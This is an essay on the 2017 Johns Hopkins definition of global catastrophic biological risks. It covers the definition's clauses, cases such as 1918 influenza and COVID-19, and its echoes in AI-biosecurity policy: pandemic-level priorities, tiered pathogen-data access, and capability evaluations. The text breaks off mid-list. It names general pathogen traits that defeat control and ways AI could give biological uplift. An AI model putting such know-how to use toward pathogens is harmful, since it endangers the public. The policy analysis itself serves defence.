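# The Johns Hopkins definition of global catastrophic biological risks as a model for defining catastrophic AI risk

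## What does the 2017 definition say, and where does it set the threshold?

A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is the risk that a biological agent, such as a virus or bacterium, will cause a worldwide disaster. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center), an American think tank that studies epidemics and biological weapons, published the first working definition of the term in August 2017. The definition's main test is whether governments and companies, working together, could control the event. It sets no minimum number of deaths. People who write laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) now have to decide where catastrophe begins in their field, and many have chosen a numerical threshold.

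The term "global catastrophic biological risk" narrows an older one, "global catastrophic risk", which means a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. This definition follows the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Authors disagree about how large the harm must be. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Gregory Lewis, who surveyed the field in 2020 while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks. Which risks count as existential is also disputed. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares an approach that counts only extinction with three others, based on lost value or lost potential, that try to include outcomes about as bad as extinction.

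D. A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, co-founded the Center in 1998. In January 2017, soon after the Center moved to Johns Hopkins from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $16 million over three years. The Center planned to spend about a third of its money and staff time on global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) that there had been little recent work on such risks in biosecurity, and that the Center did not seem to rank them as highly as Open Philanthropy did. The two organisations also set different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe.

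Seven months later, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Schoch-Spana, Cicero and colleagues, 2017) set out the definition in six pages of the journal *Health Security*, which printed ten commentaries alongside it. Tom Inglesby, the Center's director and one of the paper's thirteen authors, told the trade magazine ContagionLive that many in the profession had recognised these risks without naming them. His remark appears in *A Global Catastrophic Biologic Risk By Any Other Name* (2017), which also gives the definition in full.

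### The clauses

Under the 2017 definition, GCBRs are events in which biological agents "could lead to sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" beyond the "collective capability" of governments, international bodies and the private sector to control. The definition adds that, if unchecked, such events would cause great suffering, loss of life and sustained damage to governments, international relations, economies, social stability or global security.

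The agent may come from nature, from someone who makes and releases it on purpose, or from a laboratory that engineered it and let it escape. This clause excludes very little. It is useful because it groups the concerns of people who monitor bird flu, worry about weapons programmes or inspect laboratories, since a hospital facing the outbreak has much the same job whatever the source. Read literally, the list has a small gap, because a natural strain that leaks from a freezer was neither engineered nor deliberately released. The word "reemerging", which the definition applies to natural agents, presumably covers this case.

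"Sudden" covers a fast pandemic or an attack but excludes harm that builds over decades, and some commentators objected to it for that reason. "Extraordinary" sets the level of harm without a unit of measurement. In *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, one of the commentaries, Palmer, Tiu and colleagues support the decision not to measure harm by deaths alone. They argue that an agent that disabled people for years could do more damage than one that killed them, because the sick would be unable to work and would need expensive care, and the economic and social effects would spread further.

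"Widespread" excludes a disease that devastates only one region. The disease need not pass from person to person, or even infect people at all. The possible scenarios in *Assessing Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a talk by the paper's co-author Crystal Watson (2018), include a series of bioterrorist attacks and the loss of a major food source through biological disruption of an ecosystem. The definition therefore covers more than pandemics, though most pandemics do not meet it.

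The control clause resembles earlier definitions of "disaster" used in disaster relief, several of which were collected by EIOPA (2015), the European Union's insurance supervisor. The United Nations uses the word for a disruption that a society cannot cope with from its own resources. EM-DAT, an international disaster database, uses it for an event that overwhelms local capacity and forces a request for national or international help. In both cases, somebody at a higher level can still send help. The Center's definition applies the same idea at the highest level, where nobody is left to ask. It also counts companies among those who could help, so an outbreak that vaccine manufacturers could stop would not meet the threshold, even if every health ministry had failed to control it.

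To meet the definition, an event must be beyond control and also satisfy the conditions on speed, severity and reach, which are the vaguer part of the definition. Loss of control alone would be too broad a test, because it would include the common cold, which no government can control.

In the second sentence, "if unchecked" means that one judges the harm as it would be without an effective response. The kinds of lasting damage are joined by "or", so a wrecked economy would be enough even if no government fell. But suffering, loss of life and sustained damage are joined by "and", so a strict reader could conclude that some people must die, though the text doesn't indicate how many. The authors' explanation of what they meant to include suggests a looser reading.

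Schoch-Spana and colleagues wanted the definition to help prevent such events, make an emerging one controllable, and avoid responses that make matters worse. The second goal only makes sense with a threshold of this kind, since it means bringing an event back under control while it is happening. As an example of a response that makes matters worse, Palmer and colleagues suggest that fear of a catastrophe, even one that people only believe is under way, could push governments to reorganise themselves around lesser threats, leaving them vulnerable to greater ones for generations.

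### Why there is no minimum number of deaths

Under the Center's control threshold, an event counts as catastrophic when it exceeds what governments and the private sector together can control. The Center chose this over a fatality threshold, which would require a minimum number or share of deaths. Schoch-Spana and colleagues were inclined to include events with profound and lasting effects even if they had no potential to kill millions, and they presented this as a departure from earlier definitions. ContagionLive gives the example of infertility, which a virus might cause in most of a generation while killing almost nobody.

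Bostrom and Ćirković had not set a precise threshold either. They considered 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage too little for a global catastrophe and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion enough, but left the range in between vague. Their markers already counted economic damage as well as deaths. The Center added a test based on the response, which is whether anyone could have stopped the event.

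Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) give a much firmer number in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, published in the same issue of *Health Security*. They sort biological threats into six loose categories, with global catastrophic risk starting at roughly 100 million deaths. The lowest category is incidents, such as the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. They expect about one incident a year, with up to tens of deaths. Events, with tens to thousands of deaths, have a likelihood of about 10 percent a year, and disasters, with thousands to tens of thousands, about 1 percent. Above disasters are crises, then global catastrophic risk, and finally existential risk, which means the extinction of humanity.

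Millett and Snyder-Beattie needed numbers to compare the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction with that of ordinary biosecurity work. One of their models uses earlier research on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, which found that the probability that an attack kills more than N people is roughly N to the power of −0.5. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore makes an attack about three times rarer. For 5 billion deaths, the formula gives a probability of 0.000014. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks on that scale end in extinction, they estimate an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. For 100 million deaths, their catastrophic level, the same formula gives one attack in 10,000. They call these figures rough guesses, and the evidence behind the inputs is thin. But even a rough calculation of this kind needs a number of deaths, which the Center's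 definition doesn't give.

Open Philanthropy used another test, the effect on humanity's long-term trajectory. Lewis quotes its definition of global catastrophic risks as those "globally destabilising enough to permanently worsen humanity's future or lead to human extinction". Jaime Yassif, its program officer for biosecurity at the time, took this view in one of the 2017 commentaries and kept to it after moving to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023) defines GCBRs as events that could severely damage civilization and potentially jeopardise its long-term survival. The Center's definition includes sustained damage but doesn't require the damage to be permanent. An event from which the world took thirty years to recover could therefore meet the Center's definition but not Open Philanthropy's.

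Lewis admits that the long-term test is hard to apply. It is much easier to tell whether an event would cause severe worldwide harm than whether it would change the course of the species. Lewis therefore uses a rough indicator, the death of 10 percent of the human population, and calls that choice highly controversial. Ten percent was nearly 800 million people in 2020, eight times the figure that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used.

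The definitions disagree about antimicrobial resistance, the spread of microbes that drugs no longer kill. In one worst-case model that Lewis cites, it kills 100 million people over 35 years and cuts world output by 2 to 3.5 percent. That death toll is ten times Bostrom and Ćirković's upper marker, and it also reaches Millett and Snyder-Beattie's catastrophic level if 35 years of deaths count as a single event. Lewis excludes antimicrobial resistance because humanity survived most of its past without antibiotics. The Center's definition seems to exclude it too, but because of the word "sudden", which is unrelated to the death toll or to humanity's long-term future. The results are nearly reversed for the sterilising virus, which fails any pure count of deaths but meets the Center's definition if it spreads fast enough and nobody can stop it, and meets Open Philanthropy's if the loss of births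 does permanent harm.

There is a decent case for leaving out a numerical threshold. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* concedes that a precise cut-off may be neither possible nor meaningful. Palmer and colleagues offer a more practical reason, which they take partly from Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy. Beckstead had separated catastrophes that kill hundreds of millions from those that kill everyone, and asked which kind people should work to prevent if they care about the long-term future. Palmer and colleagues favour a broad focus for now because nobody knows which biological events could lead from the first kind to the second. They add that researchers can look for a risk's causes, and for places to intervene, without an exact threshold. This reasoning is persuasive for a research programme, but it would help less in a dispute over whether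 a particular event qualified. Palmer and colleagues themselves complain that the Center did not firmly classify its examples.

### A threshold that moves

The threshold depends on what people can control, so it shifts as their abilities change. Smallpox, which Watson used to open the 2018 talk, illustrates this. The virus killed about a third of those it infected. After 1492, smallpox, measles and other diseases reached populations in the Americas that had no immunity, and over the next century the epidemics killed up to 90 percent of the people in some of those populations. In 1947 a traveller brought smallpox to New York City. The city vaccinated millions of people, and the outbreak ended after a handful of further cases. The virus was still deadly to anyone without immunity, but by then a vaccine existed and the city government could deliver it.

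A better vaccine, or a better needle, can take a pathogen out of the category even if the pathogen itself doesn't change. Delivery deserves as much weight here as the vaccine. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine was well over a century old when the global eradication campaign began. Watson partly credits the campaign's success to a two-pronged needle so simple that the campaign could train tens of thousands of vaccinators to use it. The campaign cost about $300 million over ten years.

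Palmer and colleagues also warn that fragile public health systems could turn otherwise manageable biological risks into GCBRs. In another of the 2017 commentaries, *A Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Is Not Just About Biology*, Maurizio Barbeschi places such a risk where biology and society meet. The Center's own follow-up study of which microbes could cause a GCBR, *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens* (Adalja, Watson and colleagues, 2018), found that human failings and complex disasters can raise a pathogen to that level, and that early decisions about vaccines can be decisive. No list of dangerous organisms can therefore settle what is a GCBR, because the answer also depends on the state of factories, hospitals and governments.

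This threshold is attractive for policy because every improvement in the response narrows the range of events that meet it. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) applies a similar idea to all kinds of hazard, identifying the worst by their ability to affect several systems at once and bypass established coping capacity. But the threshold is difficult to see in advance. As Palmer and colleagues point out, weaknesses may stay hidden until something tests them, and by then the event has started. Marc Lipsitch's commentary *If a Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Materializes* (2017) is devoted to the stage at which anyone would recognise such an event. A death toll is no easier to forecast, but people can count it afterwards, whereas they may argue for decades about whether a better response would have controlled an outbreak.

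### The 1918 shorthand

Watson nevertheless implied a number in the 2018 talk, given at a conference for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. As a shorthand, Watson described GCBRs as events at or above the level of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. The benchmark was a natural choice because Simonsen and Viboud, in *Pandemics, Severity, and Context*, had already called the 1918 pandemic the most recent global event to meet the Center's definition.

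Using the shorthand in place of the definition changes its meaning, though. A threshold based on deaths would not cover the sterilising virus. It is also unclear whether "1918" means a number of deaths or a share of the population, and Watson did not say which. The 1918 pandemic killed roughly 3 to 6 percent of the world's population of about 1.8 billion, and the same share today would be roughly 230 to 460 million deaths. The talk also loosened the control clause by describing a GCBR as an event that quickly exceeds the "normal capabilities" of governments and the private sector. A bad winter can exceed the normal capabilities of a hospital system. The written definition sets a far higher threshold, since the event must exceed the collective capability of the whole world.

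Watson's answers to the audience suggest that the threshold is well below existential risk. The Center had just run Clade X, an exercise in which former senior officials responded to an imaginary engineered virus that killed more than 150 million people in about 18 months. Asked whether such a toll would bring humanity to the brink, Watson replied that the world had shown resilience to pandemics of that level before. Watson added that some risks could derail humanity without ending it.

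The Center's wording also changed. Its 2019 *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases* briefly defines a GCBR as a biological development that could harm the human species as a whole or "radically change the course of human civilization". This version omits the control clause and the word "sudden", which brings it closer to Open Philanthropy's long-term test than to the 2017 text. For the same project, Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues consulted experts from 11 countries and found that the experts had no readily shared definition of the term.

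## Which real events does the definition cover, and how has biosecurity policy used it?

In the 2017 paper, Schoch-Spana and colleagues reviewed several past epidemics, including H5N1 bird flu and the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 2009, but did not firmly decide which of them met the definition. The table applies the definition clause by clause to the 1918 influenza, the 2009 H1N1 influenza (swine flu), COVID-19 and antimicrobial resistance.

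The death tolls for 1918 and for resistance come from *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, Lewis's 2020 survey for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The H1N1 figure comes from *Pandemic Influenza (Human)*, a reference page by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). The COVID-19 figure is the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years), as cited in Johnson's *For the Good of the Globe* (2024).

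| | 1918 influenza | 2009 H1N1 influenza | COVID-19 | Antimicrobial resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 50 to 100 million | Up to 575,000 | About 15 million in 2020–21 | 100 million over 35 years (worst-case model) |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Extraordinary harm | Yes | No | Arguable | Yes, in the worst case |
| Widespread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beyond collective control | Yes | Arguable | Yes at first, then arguable | Arguable |
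| Sustained damage | Arguable | No | Arguable | Yes, in the worst case |
| Meets the definition | Yes | No | Arguable | No |

### The two influenza pandemics

The 1918 influenza is the easiest case, though less easy than its reputation suggests. About 500 million people caught it. *The 1918 Global Flu Pandemic Killed 50 Million People* (2018), an interview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), says that the lack of effective countermeasures and limited knowledge of how the disease spread made a response almost impossible, and that wartime crowding and troop movements made things worse. The pandemic meets the definition's control clause about as clearly as any event could.

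The 1918 pandemic may not meet the definition's clause on sustained damage. Lewis judges that it had relatively limited historical impact, and warns that the long-run effects of any old epidemic are hard to separate from those of other events at the time, which in 1918 included a world war. A strict reader could therefore exclude the pandemic, even though Watson used it as a benchmark. Since the Center's staff treat 1918 as the standard case, the threshold for "sustained damage" is presumably fairly low.

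The 2009 H1N1 pandemic was sudden, global and uncontained, but it killed only about 1 percent as many people as the lower estimate for the 1918 pandemic. ContagionLive reported in 2017 that it would not meet the criteria. The phrase "if unchecked" in the definition doesn't change that, because the virus came fairly close to spreading unchecked in 2009 and, like the common cold, did not cause a catastrophe.

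Palmer and colleagues blame the failure to contain H1N1 on poor vaccine delivery and other weaknesses in public health systems. Unlike in 1918, manufacturers had made a vaccine in 2009, but health systems were slow to get it to people. The definition refers to "collective capability", and it is unclear whether this means what the world could achieve if everyone acted well or what real institutions manage with their usual delays and quarrels. Containing H1N1 was probably within the world's capability in the first sense, but beyond it in the second. H1N1 was too mild to meet the definition in either case, but the distinction matters a good deal for COVID-19.

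### COVID-19

COVID-19 was sudden and reached every region. Yassif and colleagues write that the international community was "woefully unprepared" for a pandemic that killed millions and cost trillions of dollars. It was beyond control for at least the year before vaccines arrived, judging by what institutions actually managed. But Johnson attributes part of the harm to poor coordination between countries, so someone who judges by what governments could have done might say that they had the capability to control it and didn't use it.

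Biosecurity authors have mostly placed COVID-19 below the threshold for a global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR). Lewis, writing in the pandemic's first months, thought it very unlikely to threaten extinction and unlikely to do as much harm as the worst plagues in history. Yassif and colleagues call it a "warning shot" that was not a GCBR, because that threshold is extremely high. Johnson writes that even COVID-19 has not had a very significant impact compared with the biological catastrophes that might still come. *No Place to Hide?*, a paper on how regions would fare in a global catastrophe, describes natural pandemics that could far exceed COVID-19 and puts the possible direct deaths in a GCBR at tens to hundreds of millions or more.

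This agreement is weaker evidence about the Center's definition than it looks. Lewis and Yassif's group apply a test based on humanity's long-term future, which COVID-19 plainly fails. Johnson quotes the Center's definition but ranks COVID-19 by comparing it with imagined events, without checking it against each clause. Under the Center's wording, the case is close and depends on whether 15 million deaths in two years is "extraordinary" and how long the damage to economies and international relations has to last. Watson's 1918 shorthand would exclude COVID-19, since 15 million deaths is less than a third of even the lower estimate for 1918.

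Lewis's indicator of 10 percent of humanity excludes far more. In 2020 it would have taken more than fifty times the COVID-19 toll to reach it. Lewis chose the figure because it lies at the upper limit of all the disasters in recorded history, and the historical cases show how high that is:

- The Plague of Justinian, in the sixth century, killed perhaps 6 million people, or 3 percent of the world's population.
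- The Black Death killed 20 to 75 million, or about 10 percent.
- Epidemics that followed European colonisation contributed to a fall of about 80 percent in Mexico's native population during the sixteenth century.

Lewis calls these and the 1918 influenza "near-GCBRs" and gives a reason to doubt each. The three older cases left a large part of humanity untouched, either because Eurasia and the Americas had almost no contact or, in the Mexican case, because the deaths occurred on one side of the ocean. The 1918 virus spread nearly everywhere but killed a smaller share of people. The plague of Justinian may not belong on the list at all, since a 2019 review of papyri, inscriptions and pollen found little sign of a major disaster in that period. Without a clear past example, Lewis has to argue from what engineered pathogens might do. The Center's threshold is low enough that at least one past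 event meets it.

Whether Lewis's early forecast about COVID-19 was right also depends on how harm is measured. COVID-19 did less harm than the older plagues as a share of the population, as Lewis predicted, but within two years it had killed more people than the Plague of Justinian.

### Slow harm, combined harm and the role of society

Antimicrobial resistance fails for a different reason. Only the word "sudden" in the Center's definition excludes it. Its worst-case toll is as large as the highest estimate for the 1918 pandemic, but averages just under 3 million deaths a year. Lewis excludes resistance because humanity lived without antibiotics for most of its past. That reason doesn't exclude it under the Center's definition, because losing antibiotics could damage economies for decades while leaving the long-term future intact.

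People who use the definition do not always apply the word "sudden" strictly. Johnson quotes the sentence containing it, then lists extreme drug resistance across several pathogens as a possible example. ContagionLive wrote that HIV/AIDS might qualify, depending on one's perspective, although HIV took decades to do its damage.

Palmer and colleagues would drop the requirement that a catastrophe be sudden. They argue that a slow decline in a population's health, including genetic damage, belongs in the category if the eventual effects are profound. They also point out that several events, each too small to qualify on its own, could add up to a catastrophe. For example, an attacker might release different agents at once, or combine a disease with a cyberattack.

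The best argument for including "sudden" is that speed affects whether an event can be controlled. Palmer and colleagues themselves grant that a sudden attack is more likely to overwhelm the response, and a slow one at least leaves time to build new defences. Resistance doesn't fit this argument well, because governments have had decades of warning and the problem has continued to grow. The disagreement over combined events is smaller than it seems. The definition uses the plural "events", and Watson included a series of attacks among the possible scenarios. Adalja and colleagues accept that complex disasters can raise a microbe to GCBR level. They give the example of the 2017 cholera outbreak in Yemen, which broke records because of the war there but still fell short of that level.

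Slow and combined events are also the hardest to spot, so Marc Lipsitch's question about the stage at which a GCBR can be recognized is especially relevant to them. If officials can only identify a GCBR once control has failed, the label is too late to be useful. The words "could lead to" avoid this problem by letting officials act on an event's potential before the worst harm occurs, but they also make false alarms more likely. H1N1 would have been a reasonable candidate in its first weeks, before anyone knew how mild it was.

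Barbeschi, a scientist at the World Health Organization, questions whether the biological agent should be at the centre. Trade routes, burial practices, religious beliefs and the state of medicine all shaped the Black Death. In 2014 a patient in Texas had the same Ebola virus as patients in Sierra Leone, but that single case caused more panic because of where the patient was and how the media reported it. Barbeschi also stresses trust. Even if a government has a vaccine and a plan, people who don't believe it may refuse the vaccine or ignore an order to stay at home, so a footballer might be a better messenger than a minister.

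The control clause already covers much of this objection, because what governments and companies can control depends on whether people cooperate with them. But the clause lists only governments and the private sector, not the public. Someone could follow its wording closely, score a country's capability by its laboratories and stockpiles, and still badly misjudge it.

Palmer and colleagues attribute the lack of verdicts on past events partly to disagreement over the broader category of global catastrophes. Some scholars think epidemics are the only global catastrophes so far, while others think no epidemic qualifies. The Center replies that it offered a working definition, which Adalja and colleagues say was intended "to facilitate discussion and stimulate critical thinking". Palmer and colleagues accept it on those terms and expect the discussion to refine it. This defence is fair for a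 discussion paper, but less adequate once other people start to base assessments on the definition's wording.

### Do experts share the definition?

In a study the Center published in 2019, Schoch-Spana and colleagues examined how experts understood the idea. Over six months in 2017, they interviewed 44 people from 11 countries and 19 disciplines, including the life sciences, the history of plagues, public health, security and existential risk. They conducted the interviews by telephone, usually for 45 to 60 minutes. They asked what constitutes a GCBR, how the world might prevent or contain one, and how to talk about the subject persuasively. Pairs of researchers then read the transcripts and sorted the answers by theme.

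The interviewees lacked a shared definition and had different examples in mind. Most thought first of famous natural pandemics, such as the 1918 influenza and the Black Death, and of the next influenza pandemic. Those who knew recent biotechnology were more worried about engineered pathogens. The interviewees broadly agreed that biological risks keep changing as travel, cities, climate and technology change.

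The interviewers gave people only a general description of a global catastrophic risk, much like the study's own short wording, and asked for their own definition and examples of the biological kind. They did not ask anyone to accept or reject the Center's 2017 definition. The study therefore shows that the idea had no settled meaning among specialists in 2017, but not whether they would have agreed on the Center's clauses if they had seen them.

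Some interviewees disliked the term. They found it awkward and hard to translate, which makes it harder to win the worldwide support the cause needs. It could also divide people, because the core idea usually leaves out the endemic infections that burden poorer countries, since these are neither sudden nor new. A health minister whose country loses people to such a disease every year may wonder why a hypothetical event should come first.

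Schoch-Spana and colleagues concluded that advocates should use "pandemic" as a stand-in for global catastrophic biological risks, choose moderate scenarios over the most extreme ones, and stress the everyday benefits of preparation. This is sensible advice for persuading people, but it loses some of the definition's breadth, because people who hear only about pandemics are unlikely to think of a destroyed food crop.

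### From lists of microbes to traits

The Center's 2018 report on pandemic pathogens, funded by Open Philanthropy, makes the fullest use of the definition. Adalja and colleagues quote the definition in full and ask which naturally occurring microbes could cause such an event. They reviewed the scientific literature, interviewed more than 120 technical experts and tested their preliminary findings at a meeting in Baltimore in November 2017.

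Their target was the habit of preparing from a list. The United States, and many countries after it, had drawn up lists from old biological weapons programmes and recent outbreaks such as SARS. A list of this kind can't include a microbe that nobody has met yet. Adalja and colleagues proposed to look instead for the traits that would let any microbe cause a global catastrophe:

- It passes efficiently from person to person, most likely through the air.
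- It kills an appreciable share of those it infects, though the share need not be very high.
- Most people have no immunity to it, and it can evade the body's defences.
- No effective treatment or vaccine is widely available.
- Ideally for the microbe, people spread it before they feel ill or while their symptoms are mild.

Most of these traits are reasons why a response would fail, so the list in effect restates the control clause in biological terms. Gloves and gowns can stop a disease that spreads through blood, and even basic sanitation can stop one that spreads through sewage, but a disease that spreads through the air is harder to stop because people have to breathe. A disease is also harder to control if people pass it on before they have symptoms, as they do with influenza. Smallpox was not contagious during its incubation period, which helped the campaign to eradicate it.

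Adalja and colleagues concluded that the most likely natural cause of a GCBR was a respiratory RNA virus, a type that mutates quickly. They complained that only influenza had a proper surveillance system and named coronaviruses among the neglected families. COVID-19, which began in late 2019, is caused by a respiratory RNA virus from the coronavirus family. This is only modest evidence for their method, because coronaviruses were already known to be dangerous from the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003.

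The report also narrowed the idea to natural microbes that infect humans. It left out engineered agents and attacks on crops, both of which the definition covers.

The Clade X exercise of May 2018 simulated a deliberate attack, in which an engineered parainfluenza virus was released in several places around the world. The players included the former senator Tom Daschle and Julie Gerberding, who had led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Watson described the virus as about as contagious as SARS and less contagious than influenza, and as deadlier than the 1918 strain but much less deadly than Ebola. None of these traits was extreme, but the scenario ended with 150 million deaths because the virus spread faster than a vaccine could be produced. The exercise illustrated the definition's control clause, and Watson's lessons from it concern capability: faster vaccine development and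 manufacture, advance planning, and cooperation between countries. The fictional toll was about 2 percent of humanity, which meets Watson's shorthand but falls far short of Lewis's indicator.

### Preparedness scores and a rival definition

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index uses the definition more loosely. NTI and the Center created the Index, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit, to assess how well 195 countries have prepared for epidemics. On the Index's website, they recommend the 2017 paper as context for how the indicators establish measures against potential GCBRs. The Index took a purpose and an emphasis on capability from the paper. It did not need the definition's threshold, because scoring preparedness does not require deciding whether an event has crossed it.

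A country's score also doesn't measure collective capability. Johnson treats protection from GCBRs as a public good that all countries share, and borrows a distinction from economics between protections that are only as strong as the weakest participant and those that depend on the best one. If every country but one screens orders for synthetic DNA, an attacker can order from the one that doesn't. But if one well-funded country develops a new antibiotic, everyone can use it. An average of national scores would reflect neither effect, so a world with respectable scores might still be unable to control an outbreak.

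NTI helped to create the Index but defines GCBRs differently. Its website describes them as biological risks "of unprecedented scale" that could damage civilisation enough to undermine its long-term potential. The next sentence closely resembles the second half of the Center's definition, with "uncontrolled" in place of "if unchecked", and lists loss of life and harm to governments, economies, international relationships and global security. NTI's version therefore lists much the same harms but sets a higher threshold. Taken literally, "unprecedented" rules out every event in history, and even an exact repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

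The difference affects what each organisation recommends. The Center groups outbreaks from every source together, which suits people who plan a response. Yassif and colleagues think engineered pathogens are more likely than natural ones to reach NTI's threshold, and they concentrate on discouraging governments from developing biological weapons. The origin of an outbreak matters a great deal for that purpose, because a government that expects to escape blame has less to fear. They therefore support a permanent team in the office of the United Nations secretary-general to investigate outbreaks of unknown origin.

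The definition's influence on government is harder to establish. The US Department of Health and Human Services lists the 2017 paper by Schoch-Spana and colleagues in ASPR TRACIE, its online library for health emergency planners. The listing brings the paper to planners' attention but doesn't make the definition official policy. Watson said in 2018 that there were signs Clade X had influenced a bill then moving through the House of Representatives, but did not suggest that the bill contained the definition.

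## What part does the definition play in debates about AI-enabled biological risk?

The Center's work on AI does not directly use the 2017 definition. Between 2023 and 2025, the Center set out its position in five documents: the conclusions of a meeting, advice to a government institute, two versions of a research paper, and testimony to Congress. None of them cites the 2017 paper. Like that paper, they give priority to the worst events, usually under names such as "pandemic-level" or "high-consequence" risk. Three of them also give a version of the paper's reason for doing so, which is that nobody may be able to stop such an event once it starts.

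### From "catastrophic" to "pandemic-level"

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) comes closest to the definition. It is an account of a November 2023 meeting where the Center brought together 51 people to discuss what the law should require of the most capable AI models. They included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and officials from the White House and several US departments. The account describes the aim as preventing or mitigating "global catastrophic biological risks", but doesn't define the term. It recommends starting with pandemic threats that are "potentially unstoppable and could result in global loss of life".

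"Potentially unstoppable" is close to the 2017 definition's control threshold, but the rest of the wording is narrower than the definition. The definition can cover a catastrophe that kills few people, or one that doesn't spread from person to person. In 2023 the Center ranked pandemics above weapons that could cause mass casualties without spreading.

In October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models, asked for advice on models that work with biological and chemical data. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommends putting pandemic-level risks first, partly because a pathogen that can cause a pandemic is hard to stop once it is spreading. It also suggests deciding which outcomes to prevent, then working back to the abilities that would enable them and the data that would give a model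 those abilities. A definition of catastrophe would be a natural starting point for this process, but the Center uses the looser phrase "pandemic-level" and sets no threshold for it.

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that nobody can test a model for every possible biological accident or misuse. They propose starting with abilities that could help cause pandemics in people, animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm, regardless of the user's intentions. Once harm on that scale begins, they write, there may be "limited opportunity to stop" it. Two of them, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby, also helped write the 2017 definition.

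*PLOS Computational Biology* published a revised version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, in May 2025. In it, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues add that toxins and pathogens that don't spread are dangerous but self-limited. They support the priority on pandemics by citing US government policy on dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for good or harm. Their 66 references don't include the 2017 paper. The shared authors make some influence from the definition plausible, but prioritizing pandemics is common in biosecurity and doesn't require the definition.

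Jassi Pannu, a senior scholar at the Center and the lead author of both versions, testified to a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025). Pannu asked Congress to let a federal agency define the narrow group of biological AI models that pose risks to society, and described two dangers. Large language models, which answer questions in ordinary language, can provide uplift, which is extra ability to cause harm beyond what a person could do by other available means. Uplift increases the number of people who could carry out an attack. Biological AI models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences, could help to design pathogens worse than the known ones, which people in the field call "raising the ceiling of harm".

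Under the 2017 definition, an increase in the maximum harm an outbreak could cause matters more than an increase in the number of people who could start one. If a model only helped more people start outbreaks that health authorities could contain, ordinary disasters would become more frequent, but no single outbreak would meet the definition. Together, the outbreaks would meet it only if enough happened at once to overwhelm the response.

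### How the priority shapes rules for data

The priority on pandemics has already produced a detailed proposal. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would sort the data that biological AI models learn from into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Several of the authors work at the Center, and Pannu presented the scheme to Congress. The levels rise with the data's expected contribution to pandemic risk:

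- Level 0 is the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions.
- Level 1 is data on the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Data providers would manage access to it.
- Level 2 is data on certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals. Users would have to prove who they are.
- Level 3 is data on what makes viruses dangerous to humans. Users would need approval for what they planned to do.
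- Level 4 is data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than the known natural forms and could cause human pandemics. Users would go through screening first.

For the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to the data in a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Decisions would have deadlines, and researchers could appeal them. The scheme would cover only new data. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because health authorities then need to share data quickly. That exception fits the control threshold well, since secrecy during an outbreak could weaken the response.

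The restricted levels cover only viruses, so data on bacteria stay at Level 0, including data on the bacterium that caused the Black Death. Data on crop diseases never rise above Level 1, although the loss of a major food source could meet the 2017 definition. These limits are defensible if the aim is to restrict as little research as possible, and the Center's 2018 study had already identified a respiratory virus as the most likely natural cause of a GCBR. But the levels depend only on the traits of the virus, so a new vaccine would not lower them.

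There is some evidence that restricting data works. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain data on viruses, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it improved. The scheme also assumes that models need both genetic sequences and laboratory measurements of what viruses do. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if this became common.

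### What can a test of a model measure?

The 2017 definition describes an event of any origin. A safety test of an AI model has a different task, which is to judge how much the model adds to the chance of such an event. Five things have to happen between the model and the catastrophe:

1. The model has a dangerous ability. Tests can measure this directly with questions or computer tasks.
2. A user gains from it. Trials can compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.
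3. The user obtains a working pathogen. Testers can score plans or use harmless substitutes, but a complete test would create the danger it was meant to prevent.
4. The pathogen causes a large outbreak. This depends on the pathogen and on where and how people meet it, which a test of the model can't measure.
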